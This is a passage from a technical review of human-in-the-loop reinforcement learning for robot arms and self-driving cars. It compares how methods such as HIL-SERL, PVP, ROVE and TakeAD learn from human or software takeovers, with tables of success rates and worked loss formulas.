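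This matters particularly for ROVE because its value estimates are deliberately optimistic. They give more weight to outcomes that were better than expected, so that many failures don't outweigh one good recovery. If clumsy actions are labeled as part of a recovery, this optimism makes the error worse.

The researchers tested different penalty positions and horizons on a task in which the robot erases marks from a whiteboard. The horizon is the number of steps the critic looks ahead before relying on its next estimate.

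| Horizon | Penalty after adaptation | Penalty at takeover onset |
|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 80% | Not tested |
| 50 steps | 65% | 50% |

The longer horizon therefore accounts for 15 points of the drop from 80% to 50%, and the earlier penalty for the other 15. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so moving the penalty changed the result by only three successes, which could easily be chance. Nobody tested the earlier penalty with the shorter horizon that ROVE normally uses.

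The evidence that clumsy takeovers harm imitation is stronger. On both tasks tested, HG-DAgger, which used the same kind of data and copied all the human actions, did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations. Its robot often hesitated, much as the operators had. Over three rounds of training, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on putting bread into a toaster.

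### Supervisors who never become skilled

ROVE relies on the operator performing well after a short adjustment, but some supervisors stay poor throughout. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this harms PVP and cite an appendix, which contains only the theoretical limit on undesirable actions during training and no experiment with poor drivers. Every participant in their user study had a driving licence and had to complete at least ten successful practice drives. They suggest penalising bad demonstrations with a cost function, which someone would have to write.

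Xue, An and Yan (2025) tested PVP and RLIF with less skilled drivers in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*. The participants were students with little or no knowledge of MetaDrive, and the software added random delays to the controls and sometimes sped up the simulation. After 20,000 steps, PVP succeeded in 17% of tests and RLIF in 19%. PVP had reached 46% after 10,000 steps in Cai and colleagues' experiment, so the short training alone probably doesn't explain its low score.

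Their own method, AGSA, succeeded in 40%. It has a second program, the gating agent, that decides when to ask for help. The procedure is:

1. The gating agent requests a takeover when it expects human control to give a better result.
2. The person judges whether the request was justified.
3. The person controls the car for a fixed number of steps.
4. The person says whether this correction was better than their previous one.

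The gating agent learns from both judgements. The driving agent gets the same penalty as in RLIF but never trains on the human's actions, so it can't learn bad habits directly from a clumsy correction. The correction may still leave the car in a poor position when the driving agent resumes control.

People had to pay attention for only 7,900 steps with AGSA, compared with all 20,000 for PVP and RLIF. In tests, AGSA's car had a higher safety cost than RLIF's (5.8 versus 3.9 per episode), but it also got further along its routes.

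AGSA depends on people comparing two corrections reliably, which Xue and colleagues assume they can do even if they drive badly. Their simulated robot tests don't check this assumption, because the feedback came from the true reward and trained value functions rather than from people.

AGSA also did much worse when takeovers were long. On a simulated hopping robot, the score fell from 94 to 31 when takeovers lasted ten steps instead of four. Trained policies stood in for people in that test, and they needed no time to adapt. At ten commands a second, four steps last 0.4 seconds, so the takeover would end while the person in the peg example was still pushing the wrong way.

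Letting software decide when to ask for help is also risky in a real car. Peng and colleagues warn that such methods endanger people by not giving them full control.

### Corrections made from a recording

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of reaction time. In its method, ICoPro, a person watches a recorded stretch of behaviour, picks a bad moment and gives a better action. The person isn't taking over live, so these corrections can't prevent an accident.

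ICoPro trains the value of the corrected action to exceed that of every other action by a set margin. It also trains on an ordinary reward. A reward for speed can counteract a person's mistaken advice to brake on an empty road, and the corrections can restrain the car if the reward makes it drive too aggressively.

To simulate unreliable people, Jiang and colleagues replaced some corrections with random actions. ICoPro performed well as long as fewer than about 25% of the corrections were random. At 50%, it could still perform significantly better than the simulated labeller.

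Random errors are easier to overcome than consistent ones because they point in different directions. ICoPro can overcome a consistent error, such as always braking too early, only if the reward favours better driving in those situations. In tests with labellers that were worse at choosing both the moment and the action, ICoPro also overcame their errors in most cases.

With fewer than 500 corrections from real people, ICoPro's simulated car crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for a policy cloned from the same corrections.

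### Which errors each method tolerates

Most of these methods have a problem when the supervisor takes over for a reason other than a mistake by the agent, such as wanting a break. The simplest remedy is to record the reason for each takeover and leave those takeovers out of the training data. None of the experiments varied delay, reason and skill separately with real people, so the table is based mostly on how each method works.

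| Method | Late takeover | Takeover without a mistake | Clumsy control |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF | Partly, through TD updates | Only if such takeovers occur at random | Yes, as its tests with weak experts showed |
| PVP | No; may reward the mistake | No; labels a good agent action −1 | No; labels human actions +1 |
| LfDI | Yes, if the person can estimate the delay | No | No |
| Q-OIL | Yes; doesn't need to find the mistake | Mostly; the bonus is small | Partly; relies on the task reward |
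| Res-HIL | Directly for 0.43 s, then through TD updates | Mostly; the penalty is small and capped | Not tested; copies the corrections |
| ROVE | Partly; its penalty also covers earlier steps | No; applies the full penalty | Yes, if somebody marks the end of adaptation |
| ICoPro | Does not arise | Does not arise | Yes, if errors are random and fairly rare |
| AGSA | Software chooses the moment | Yes; the person can reject the request | Yes, if the person's judgements are accurate |

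## How well does it work on robot arms and hands?

Most recent researchers working on robot arms build on HIL-SERL or compare their methods with it. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained it on twelve tasks, such as inserting memory cards and assembling a shelf. It succeeded in 100 out of 100 test attempts on every task. Other groups have since measured success rates from 98% down to 0% for the same system.

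### How HIL-SERL trains a robot

Training a robot on a new task takes five steps:

1. A person steers the arm through the task and labels about 200 moments as success and 1,000 as failure, which takes around five minutes.
2. A classifier learns from these images to recognise success. It then supplies the reward, which is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.
3. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
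4. The robot practises at ten commands a second. The person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble.
5. RLPD, the algorithm that RLIF also uses, trains on batches drawn half from the demonstration buffer and half from a second buffer of practice data.

Corrections go into both buffers, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. If there are 2,000 demonstration steps, 2,000 correction steps and 18,000 robot steps, a batch of 200 contains about 50 demonstration steps, 60 correction steps and 90 robot steps. Each correction step is therefore used six times as often as each robot step.

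HIL-SERL uses takeovers as data and doesn't penalise them or record why they happened. RLIF, by contrast, learned to insert a peg with takeovers as its only reward. Under HIL-SERL, a nervous operator therefore can't teach the robot that a safe movement is bad by interrupting it, but the robot can get credit for a success that the person rescued.

This is probably why Luo, Xu and colleagues give specific advice on how to intervene. The operator should step in often at first and less as the robot improves, make specific corrections, and otherwise let the robot explore. The operator should also avoid repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the Q-values early in training and make learning unstable.

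Several engineering choices also help. A pretrained network processes the camera images, and a low-level controller limits the force of collisions. The software measures the arm's position relative to where the attempt began, so the policy can still work if the target moves. A separate critic handles the gripper, which can only open, close or stay as it is.

### What it achieved

For comparison, Luo, Xu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. On the last two tasks in the table, where taking over is impractical, they instead used behavior cloning on 50 and 200 demonstrations.

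| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation and HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 and 4.8 |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 and 3.3 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 and 6.7 |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 and 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 h | 77% | 100% | 6.5 and 2.7 |
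| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 h | 79% | 100% | 5.0 and 2.4 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 h | 35% | 100% | 8.9 and 2.4 |
| Fit a car dashboard part, two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 and 8.8 |
| Hand over an object, two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 and 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt, two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 and 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | not reported |
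| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 and 3.8 |

A hundred successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, so these policies are very reliable. The robot also assembled the whole shelf in all 10 attempts, compared with 1 out of 10 for imitation, although each stage could be retried once.

The comparison with imitation is strong evidence for adding reinforcement learning, because the amount of human help was similar. The only extra human work for HIL-SERL was a few minutes of labelling for the classifier. HIL-SERL's speed comes from discounting, which makes earlier successes worth more, whereas imitation doesn't reward the robot for working faster than its teacher. With the discount factor of 0.97 used for the solid-state drive, a success after 3.3 seconds is worth 0.37 at the start of the attempt, and one after 6.7 seconds is worth 0.13.

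However, the tasks were narrow. The arm's starting position usually varied by only a few centimetres, and Luo, Xu and colleagues did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings. In Ankile and colleagues' simulated nut task, HIL-SERL almost always failed when the starting area was much larger.

Most of this research uses arms with simple grippers, so there is less evidence about robot hands. WHIRL has the best result described so far.

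### What the corrections contribute

Luo, Xu and colleagues also trained the system without corrections, but gave it 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so.

| Task | No human data | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard part | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

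On the two assembly tasks, robots trained with corrections did much better than robots trained without them, even when the latter had ten times as many demonstrations, which rarely cover the robot's own mistakes. Demonstrations were enough for flipping an object, a quick movement that leaves little time for corrections. The Jenga robot also trained without corrections, and a person, rather than the classifier, judged each attempt.

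Over training, the share of steps under human control fell to zero. With HG-DAgger it did not fall consistently.

### Using corrections to shape the policy and the critic

HIL-SERL leaves out the judgement that the robot's action was wrong. Three methods from 2026 add it, and all three keep a task reward.

*OHP-RL* stores the human action and the rejected agent action as a pair. In addition to maximising the Q-value, the policy minimises

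β(s) [ ‖a − a_human‖ − ‖a − a_rejected‖ ]

which pulls its action a towards the correction and away from the rejected action. The gate β(s) sets the strength of this pull. In states where the person took over, its training target is

σ( Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_policy) )

where a_policy is what the policy would do now. The pull should therefore weaken once the robot has found something better than the correction. In states without a takeover, training pushes the gate towards zero.

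With a reward of 1 for success, Q-values lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the target can only range from about 0.27 to 0.73. Even a robot that has clearly surpassed its teacher is therefore still pulled somewhat towards the old correction. The learned gate still seems to help. On the bell task it gave 100% success, compared with 76% for a constant gate of 0.5.

PACT, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, lowers the training targets for the bad stretch before a takeover and trains the policy directly towards the correction. On the insertion task, the full method succeeded in 90% of attempts after 30 minutes, compared with 60% without the lower targets and 80% without the direct training. The better credit assignment from lowering the targets therefore seems to matter more than the direct training, at least on this task.

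*ReF-HIL* addresses the opposite error, in which the critic undervalues human actions. It trains a separate network on successful human experience to propose a reference action and estimate its value. If the estimate is 0.6 and the main critic values the same action at only 0.2, training raises the critic's value. If the critic values it at 0.8, the method makes no correction, so the robot can still learn that an action is worth more than the estimate.

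For each takeover, the method also ranks up to ten of the agent's preceding actions below the reference action. People can mark states the robot can't recover from, and the critic learns that these states lead to failure.

*ReF-HIL* learns a region, called a fence, of actions similar to those people have taken. The policy chooses the action with the highest value inside the fence, and training pulls it back towards the reference action if it goes outside. This lets the robot improve on its teacher without trying very unfamiliar movements.

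The table shows success rates without human help. The HIL-SERL figures come from each group's own runs.

| Method | Task | HIL-SERL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | Press a bell | 98% | 100% |
| | Push a ball | 36% | 70% |
| | Move a sandbag | 16% | 68% |
| PACT | Press a toaster handle | 85% | 95% |
| | Insert a block | 73% | 90% |
| | Pick up a banana | 67% | 95% |
| | Pick and place | 55% | 70% |
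| | Move a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% |
| ReF-HIL | Push a T-shaped block | 16.7% | 100% |
| | Unscrew a cap | 1.7% | 100% |
| | Fit a gear | 6.7% | 95% |
| | Pick up and insert a plug | 0% | 91.7% |
| | Route two cables | 0% | 95% |

ReF-HIL's figures come from 60 test episodes per task. The other two papers don't report the number of trials, although OHP-RL's success rates are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 trials.

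ReF-HIL reached 90% success on each task after 18 to 63 minutes of training. On the cable task, removing the guidance for the critic cut the final success rate from 95% to 46.7%, and removing the fence cut it to 76.7%. The fence didn't help on the gear task, where the robot without it succeeded in every attempt and in about half the time. Adding an imitation penalty inside the fence resulted in 45% success on the cable task after 70 minutes, compared with 90% without the penalty, though this comparison used one training run per version.

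*OHP-RL* also tested two methods from driving research. HACO, which uses no task reward, succeeded in 0%, 6% and 4% of attempts on the three tasks. A version of PVP modified to put a smaller label on only the first step of each takeover reached 100%, 32% and 34%. HACO's way of learning from takeovers without a task reward therefore transferred badly to these tasks.

In another test, the operator moved the arm to a safe area instead of helping it towards the goal. OHP-RL's success rate with the sandbag fell from 68% to 52%. The rate for SiLRI, a method that relies more on imitating corrections, fell from 66% to 30%. So a correction can be useful as evidence against the agent's action even when it isn't worth copying.

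### Why HIL-SERL's scores differ so much

Training time explains part of the difference. HIL-SERL originally needed 2.5 hours to learn to pick up and insert a USB plug. ReF-HIL reached 90% on a similar plug task after 41 minutes, and a HIL-SERL run of similar length might well have learned very little.

The ranking of the baselines differs between papers. In the *ReF-HIL* experiments, HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks, by 86.7% to 16.7% on the T-shaped block. HIL-SERL had won every comparison in its own paper, and it also beat HG-DAgger on all three OHP-RL tasks. Short runs tend to favour imitation because it can use a correction immediately, while a critic first has to learn which actions lead to success.

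But training time can't be the whole explanation. In the PACT experiments, HIL-SERL trained for 143 minutes on moving a part between pegs, longer than nine of the twelve original runs, and still reached only 10%.

Tasks with the same name can also differ. Luo, Xu and colleagues counted a memory card as inserted before it locked into place, so that they could easily remove it. In *UniIntervene* (June 2026), the card had to lock, and HIL-SERL succeeded in 85% of attempts.

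Experience with the system probably matters too. Its developers chose the cameras, starting positions and takeover style to suit it, while later groups had to adapt the public code to their own robots.

The original 100% therefore shows what HIL-SERL can do with expert users, enough time and a narrow task. The later experiments are good evidence that using more of the information in a takeover speeds up learning. They are weaker evidence of how well HIL-SERL would eventually perform, because few of them trained it for as long as its developers did.

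### Letting software do most of the intervening

The methods above still need somebody to watch the robot throughout training. *UniIntervene* gives most of that work to a learned module. The module estimates how far the task has progressed, V, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates a risk from the last eight steps:

R = (1 − V) · Σ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

where ΔVᵢ is the progress made i steps ago. The risk is positive when recent progress, with newer steps counting more, averages less than 0.005 per step. Suppose a robot is stuck at V = 0.3. The sum is 0.028 and R is 0.02, just above the threshold of zero, so the module takes over. If V had been rising by 0.01 per step, R would be about −0.02 and the robot would carry on.

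After taking over, the module searches earlier recordings for a similar state that led to a better one. A recovery policy then steers the arm towards that better state for eight steps. A person can still take over when the robot does something unsafe or unfamiliar.

On five tasks with a real arm, adding the module to HIL-SERL cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, a 57% relative reduction. Average success rose from 81% to 88%. The paper calls this an 8.6% improvement, which is also a relative figure. With 20 test episodes per task, the gain is 7 extra successes in 100 attempts, which could be chance. The reduction in human work is much clearer, though it doesn't count the work that went into the earlier recordings the module learned from.

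The October successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns when to intervene while the robot is training. It chooses between three controllers:

- the robot's own policy
- a controller that steers the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration
- CodePolicy, a program that carries out a plan for the task, using estimated positions of the objects

A scheduler learns a Q-value for each option and receives a small penalty for using either form of help. It must let the robot act alone at regular intervals so that it can detect when the robot has improved.

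| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

These figures cover five tasks with 60 test episodes each. In this second test, the earlier system again reduced human work but no longer had a higher success rate than HIL-SERL, which supports the view that its earlier lead was small or due to chance.

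Human effort also varied between the two sets of experiments, even though the same laboratory ran both with the same model of arm. When HIL-SERL was trained to fold a towel, people controlled 49.8% of steps in the first set and 76.6% in the second.

### What the remaining human takeovers mean

With UniIntervene++, the robot received help on 56% of training steps, about as much as with HIL-SERL. Software provided nearly all of this help, which declined as the robot improved. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

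Some of the human work now happens earlier, because somebody has to give CodePolicy suitable movements and a way to locate the objects. Without CodePolicy, the success rate fell to 0% on both tasks tested, because the robot had almost no successes to learn from.

In ordinary training, a person may take over because the robot is about to break something or because it is making no progress. When software handles the second case, the few remaining human takeovers are better evidence of danger. This could help a method that learns a safety constraint, but there would be very little data. On a run of 82,000 steps, 0.77% is about 630 steps, and on the towel task people controlled no steps.

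The absence of a human takeover also becomes harder to interpret, because it may mean that the person approved or that the software stepped in first. A method such as Expert Intervention Learning, which treats uninterrupted driving as good enough, would have to distinguish these two cases.

UniIntervene's module takes over when its own estimate of progress stalls, so its takeovers don't express a human preference. If PVP gave the module's actions a value of +1, the robot would learn to match that estimate, including its mistakes. HIL-SERL avoids this problem because its reward comes from the success classifier, whether a human or a module makes the correction.

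### Corrections for large pretrained robot models

HIL-SERL trains a small policy for one task. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are pretrained on data from many robots and tasks, but they can still fail at precise work. In the *UniIntervene* experiments, a VLA called π0.5, fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations per task, picked up an aubergine in 95% of attempts but inserted a memory card in only 10%.

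VLAs are difficult to train with ordinary reinforcement learning because they are large and often generate whole sequences of movements in several steps. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5, avoids this difficulty in π*0.6 (November 2025) with a method called RECAP. It turns the result of reinforcement learning into a label that the model can read:

1. The robot practises, and people correct some of its mistakes.
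2. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The software labels each movement as good or poor, depending on whether it brought success closer than expected.
4. The VLA trains on all the data, with the label as part of its input.
5. When the robot works alone, the software always asks for a good movement.

Suppose the network predicts 40 steps to go. After a movement of 10 steps, it should predict 30. If it predicts 22, the movement gained 8 steps and counts as good. If it predicts 35, the movement lost 5 and counts as poor. The model still learns from the poor movement, but as an example of what to do when the label is "poor".

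RECAP labels all human corrections as good, even clumsy ones, so like PVP it assumes that the person acts well. Physical Intelligence tested it on tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and reported that it more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour in some of the hardest cases and roughly halved the failure rate.

Work from 2026 relaxes the assumption that corrections are good. ROVE separates the operator's clumsy adjustment from the recovery that follows, and GR-BC weights movements by the progress they make. With π0.5, GR-BC performs much better than equal weighting, which suggests that even a large pretrained model benefits from choosing carefully which corrections to copy.

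## How well does it work in cars?

In 2018 a small electric car learned within 15 minutes to stay in its lane, using a safety driver's takeovers as feedback. Much of the recent research instead starts with driving models that already handle ordinary traffic and improves them with recordings of moments when somebody had to take over. The main tests of this approach have been in simulation.

### Fifteen minutes on a private road

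*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) rewarded a car for its forward speed at every step and ended the episode when the safety driver took over. Without discounting, the total reward is the distance the car covers before a takeover. There is no separate penalty for a takeover, because it already stops the car from earning more reward. A car that stands still earns nothing, whereas under RLIF it would do as well as one that drives a perfect trip.

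With the discount factor of 0.9 used in training, a takeover five steps away removes 59% of the value of driving on forever, while one 30 steps away removes only 4%. The car therefore learns mainly from takeovers that are about to happen. This is enough for lane following, but not for tasks like choosing the correct lane well before a junction.

The car, a two-seat Renault Twizy with one forward camera, drove on a 250-metre stretch of private road. An episode also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. After each takeover, the safety driver returned the car to the middle of the lane while the on-board computer trained for about 25 seconds.

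| Policy | Training | Metres per takeover in the test | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 7.35 | 34 |
| Driving straight ahead | None | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 143.2 | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | No takeover | 0 |

The best policy used a second network to compress each camera image into a short list of numbers. It drove 195.5 metres in training, less than the length of the road it then completed alone.

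This shows that a real car can learn a simple skill very quickly from takeovers. But the car was trained and tested on the same short road, and the table gives the best result for each policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about driving elsewhere or in traffic.

Kendall and colleagues also let the safety driver choose "undo" after a takeover that had nothing to do with the car's driving, such as when another driver wanted to use the road. This discarded the episode and restored the policy to its earlier state.

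The paper lists several limitations. The reward doesn't include a destination, and the car could learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across oncoming traffic. Feedback also becomes scarcer as the car improves. A kilometre of driving produces 136 takeovers at one every 7.35 metres, but only seven at one every 143.2 metres.

### A real vehicle trained with proxy values

Later methods also learned from what the person did during a takeover. *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that occasional guidance was enough to improve training, and that the people giving it didn't need to be experts.

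*From Learning to Mastery*, from October 2025, describes a method called H-DSAC that brings PVP's labels of +1 and −1 to a real vehicle. PVP's critic predicts a single value for each action. H-DSAC's critic predicts a bell curve with mean Q and spread σ. For a label y, training minimises

(y − Q)² / 2σ² + η log σ

where η controls how quickly the spread adjusts. The pull on the mean is (y − Q)/σ², so a label has less effect where the critic is unsure. Suppose a human action has the label 1 and a current mean of 0.5. The pull is 2 if σ is 0.5, but only 0.5 if σ is 1. The same rule applies to the TD updates that carry the labels to other states, and it is meant to prevent values that are too high.

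The researchers trained the vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among ordinary pedestrians, bicycles and cars. A driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Existing software detected obstacles and converted them into 240 distance measurements. The policy received these instead of raw camera images, along with the car's position in the lane and the next 30 points on its route.

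Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which is nearly three hours, although the researchers reported about two. Takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps and then became rarer. They rose sharply at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced more complex situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. The rate fell again by 60,000 steps, and by 80,000 the vehicle could complete the training route alone.

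The researchers then tested it on the training route and on a second route. It yielded to a pedestrian, drove around obstacles and crossed a busy junction. These are harder conditions than Kendall and colleagues' empty road, but the evidence is mostly descriptions of successful drives. The researchers report no count of test runs or failures, no repeated training run and no other method tested on the same vehicle.

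The researchers did compare methods in the MetaDrive simulator, where H-DSAC succeeded in 83% of tests and PVP in 80%, a difference within the variation between runs. H-DSAC's safety cost, which counts crashes, was 0.31 per test episode, compared with 0.65 for PVP. The bell curve may therefore help more with avoiding crashes than with reaching the destination.

In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) let software decide when an expert should take over. Their method, SAGE, combines the predicted chance of a safety violation with the uncertainty of that prediction, and hands over control when the result exceeds a threshold, which is lower in unfamiliar situations. For example, values of 0.2 and 0.6 with equal weight give 0.4. If the threshold were 0.5 on a familiar road and 0.3 on an unfamiliar one, the expert would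 take over only on the unfamiliar road. Depending on the experiment, the expert was a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. The physical tests used a mobile robot, not a road car.

### Four studies of recorded takeovers

A company with a supervised fleet already has recordings of takeovers, so it can train on them without putting an unfinished policy on the road. Four recent studies test ways of doing this:

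- Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, look for the cause of each takeover.
- Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, combine imitation with comparisons between actions.
- Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, also use the second before a takeover.
- Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, correct for drivers who take over late or without need.

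All four used closed-loop tests, in which the model's decisions determine where the car goes next. An open-loop test only compares the model's plan with a recording, so small errors can't build up.

| Study | Who took over | Closed-loop test | Success in the comparison | Success with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Human drivers in robotaxis | Two kinds of scene rebuilt in the CARLA simulator | 55% and 58%, after training on plain replays | 82% and 81% |
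| Liu, Gao and colleagues | A rule-based program | 220 CARLA routes | 25.4%, before training on takeovers | 40.8% |
| Gao and colleagues | The same program | The same 220 routes | 64.8%, before training on takeovers | 73.7% |
| Ren and colleagues | Drivers and testers in production cars | 587 scenes rebuilt from recordings | 70.9%, before training on takeovers | 81.6% |

The gains are substantial, but none of these results comes from a car on a road.

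### Finding the cause of a disengagement

A disengagement occurs when the driver or the system ends automated driving. Zhou and colleagues collected 2,843 disengagements from robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. Their method, DRARL, looks for a road user whose behavior the driving policy had rarely encountered in training.

To find the cause of a disengagement, DRARL uses a prediction model that learns from the policy's own training history how other road users move. For each road user in the recording, the model generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01%, the behaviour counts as unfamiliar, and DRARL treats the first such moment as the start of the cause. If there is no such moment, DRARL leaves the disengagement out of training.

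Suppose a pedestrian who would normally wait at the kerb starts to run, and the safety driver brakes two seconds later. DRARL rebuilds the scene in simulation and trains the policy there with an ordinary reward for speed, progress and avoiding collisions. In some episodes the pedestrian runs as recorded, while in others a behaviour model controls the pedestrian from the moment the run began, so the pedestrian probably won't run. The mix is meant to keep the car from learning to brake for everyone at the kerb. DRARL uses the takeover only to help select the scene and does not train on the driver's correction.

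The results depend heavily on where the cause is taken to start. When Zhou and colleagues chose that moment at random, the pass rates were 49% and 50%, and the car got stuck in 39% of the tests with pedestrians and cyclists. Starting at the moment of the takeover hardly improved the policy, because the mistake had already happened. With DRARL the car never collided in these tests, so it must have got stuck in the 18% that it failed.

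The evidence that DRARL can recognise irrelevant takeovers is weaker. DRARL correctly found no cause in 92.5% of 2,400 "casual disengagements", but these were moments from normal driving in which nobody had taken over. In another test it was right 94.7% of the time, but the driver was a program that stopped for rubbish on a simulated road.

DRARL's definition of a cause is also narrow. If the driver takes over because the car misses a turn, DRARL may find no unusual road user and discard a real mistake. In Ren and colleagues' data from production cars, navigation problems were the largest group, at 35.8% of takeovers.

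### Imitation first, then comparison

TakeAD, the method by Liu, Gao and colleagues, uses a program called PDM-Lite as its supervisor. PDM-Lite has access to the exact position of everything in the simulator. It takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs too much from the model's.

The driving model chooses from fixed lists of 4,096 paths and a few settings for the throttle, brake and steering, and it assigns a probability to each option. Training has two stages. The first adds the supervisor's actions to the original demonstrations and imitates them all, as in DAgger. The second compares the supervisor's choice with the model's most probable one and minimises

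−log σ( β [ log π(a_expert|s) − log π(a_model|s) ] − m ) + log σ(−m)

where σ is the logistic function, and β and the margin m are both 0.1. If the supervisor's choice has a probability of 0.1 and the model's favourite has 0.4, the loss is 0.075. Training reduces it by making the supervisor's choice more likely relative to the favourite. Once the supervisor's choice is itself the favourite, the two log terms cancel, the loss is 0 and training on that example stops. PPL's similar loss has no such stopping point and keeps pushing the two actions apart.

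Unlike imitation, the comparison directly targets the wrong action that the model prefers, but it has less to work with if the model hardly ever considers the right one. After one round of training, the results were:

| Training on takeovers | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 25.4% |
| Imitation only | 29.8% |
| Comparison only | 33.2% |
| Imitation, then comparison | 34.9% |

The comparison stage contributed more than imitation and took less time, about 3 of the 18 hours in each round. Success rose to 40.8% after four rounds and then levelled off, far below the supervisor's 83.5%. Liu, Gao and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited inputs, since it can detect a traffic light but not whether it is red.

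TakeAD's supervisor has much more information than a human driver and doesn't need time to react. The results therefore show what good corrections can add, but not how well the method would work with late or unnecessary ones.

### A warning in the second before a takeover

Gao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on TakeAD, apply takeovers to a vision-language-action model. The model writes a short sentence about what the car should do, then plans a path that depends on it. PDM-Lite takes over for 2.5 seconds when the model fails to slow down behind another car, is about to collide or gets stuck.

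The second before the takeover contains no expert action to imitate, but the software uses the reason for the takeover to label that second with a suitable sentence, such as an instruction to stop at once. The model learns to produce the sentence earlier, and because the path depends on the sentence, the car should also react earlier.

The next stage uses reinforcement learning in two-second reconstructions of the takeovers. The model tries eight responses, and each loses points for a collision and for its distance from the expert's path. Responses that score above the group's average become more likely.

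The table shows the effect of adding each part during the first of three training rounds. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit a road user ahead if both kept their current speeds, averaged over the road users it meets.

| Training | Success | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on takeovers | 64.8% | 7.23 s |
| Takeover recordings | 68.5% | 7.56 s |
| With more urgent sentences | 68.0% | 7.53 s |
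| With labels before the takeover | 68.4% | 7.99 s |
| With reinforcement learning | 68.8% | 8.16 s |

Nearly all of the gain in success came from the takeover recordings. The later differences amount to about one route out of 220, so they could easily be chance. The labels before the takeover gave the car almost half a second more time to react, as intended.

The benefit was larger when Gao and colleagues switched off a rule that pushes the car forward if it stands still for too long. Without that rule, the success rate rose from 55.5% to 68.2% over the full training, probably because takeovers had shown the model how to get moving again.

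Another experiment varied the share of takeover data in the training batches. A share of 20% worked best, and training on takeover data alone worked worst. IWR's half-and-half mixture is therefore not a safe default for a large driving model, which can lose some of its ordinary driving skill if it is trained on too many emergencies.

### Moving a late correction earlier

Of the four studies, Ren and colleagues', published in November 2026, most closely matches how a carmaker would use takeovers. Its 11,162 recordings come from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each covers the 30 seconds before and after a takeover by a driver or safety tester. Besides navigation, the main causes of takeovers were lane changes (33.5%) and obstacles (22.3%).

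Suppose a road worker steps into the car's path and the driver brakes two seconds later. A model that copies the recording learns to drive on for two seconds and then brake. Ren and colleagues shift the correction earlier. With a shift of 1.5 seconds, the model learns to brake after half a second.

Shifting the correction can also make the car turn into a side street too early and hit the kerb. The software therefore creates several possible paths: five versions of the correction, shifted by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, plus 32 plans from the deployed model and three random variations of each. If the takeover was unnecessary, the model's own plan may be the best choice.

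A separate network learns to score these paths. In ordinary driving and after takeovers, it learns to prefer the path closest to what the car actually did. This signal has only a tenth of its normal weight in the six seconds before a takeover, where the network also minimises

log( 1 + exp( s_recorded − s_others ) )

Here s_recorded is the score of the recorded path and s_others is a type of average over the alternatives. The loss is 1.31 if the recorded path scores one point higher than the others and 0.31 if it scores one point lower. The network therefore learns that the driving before a takeover was probably worse than the alternatives, without a label for which alternative was right.

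The best-scoring path replaces the recorded one only in those six seconds and only if its score is clearly higher. This happened for 34% of the training targets in that period. When Ren and colleagues removed these limits, the share of targets replaced rose to 78% and success fell by two points.

They tested the models on scenes rebuilt from other takeover recordings. The simulator renders new camera and lidar data as the car leaves its recorded path. The table shows success rates overall and for two difficult manoeuvres.

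| Model | All scenes | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
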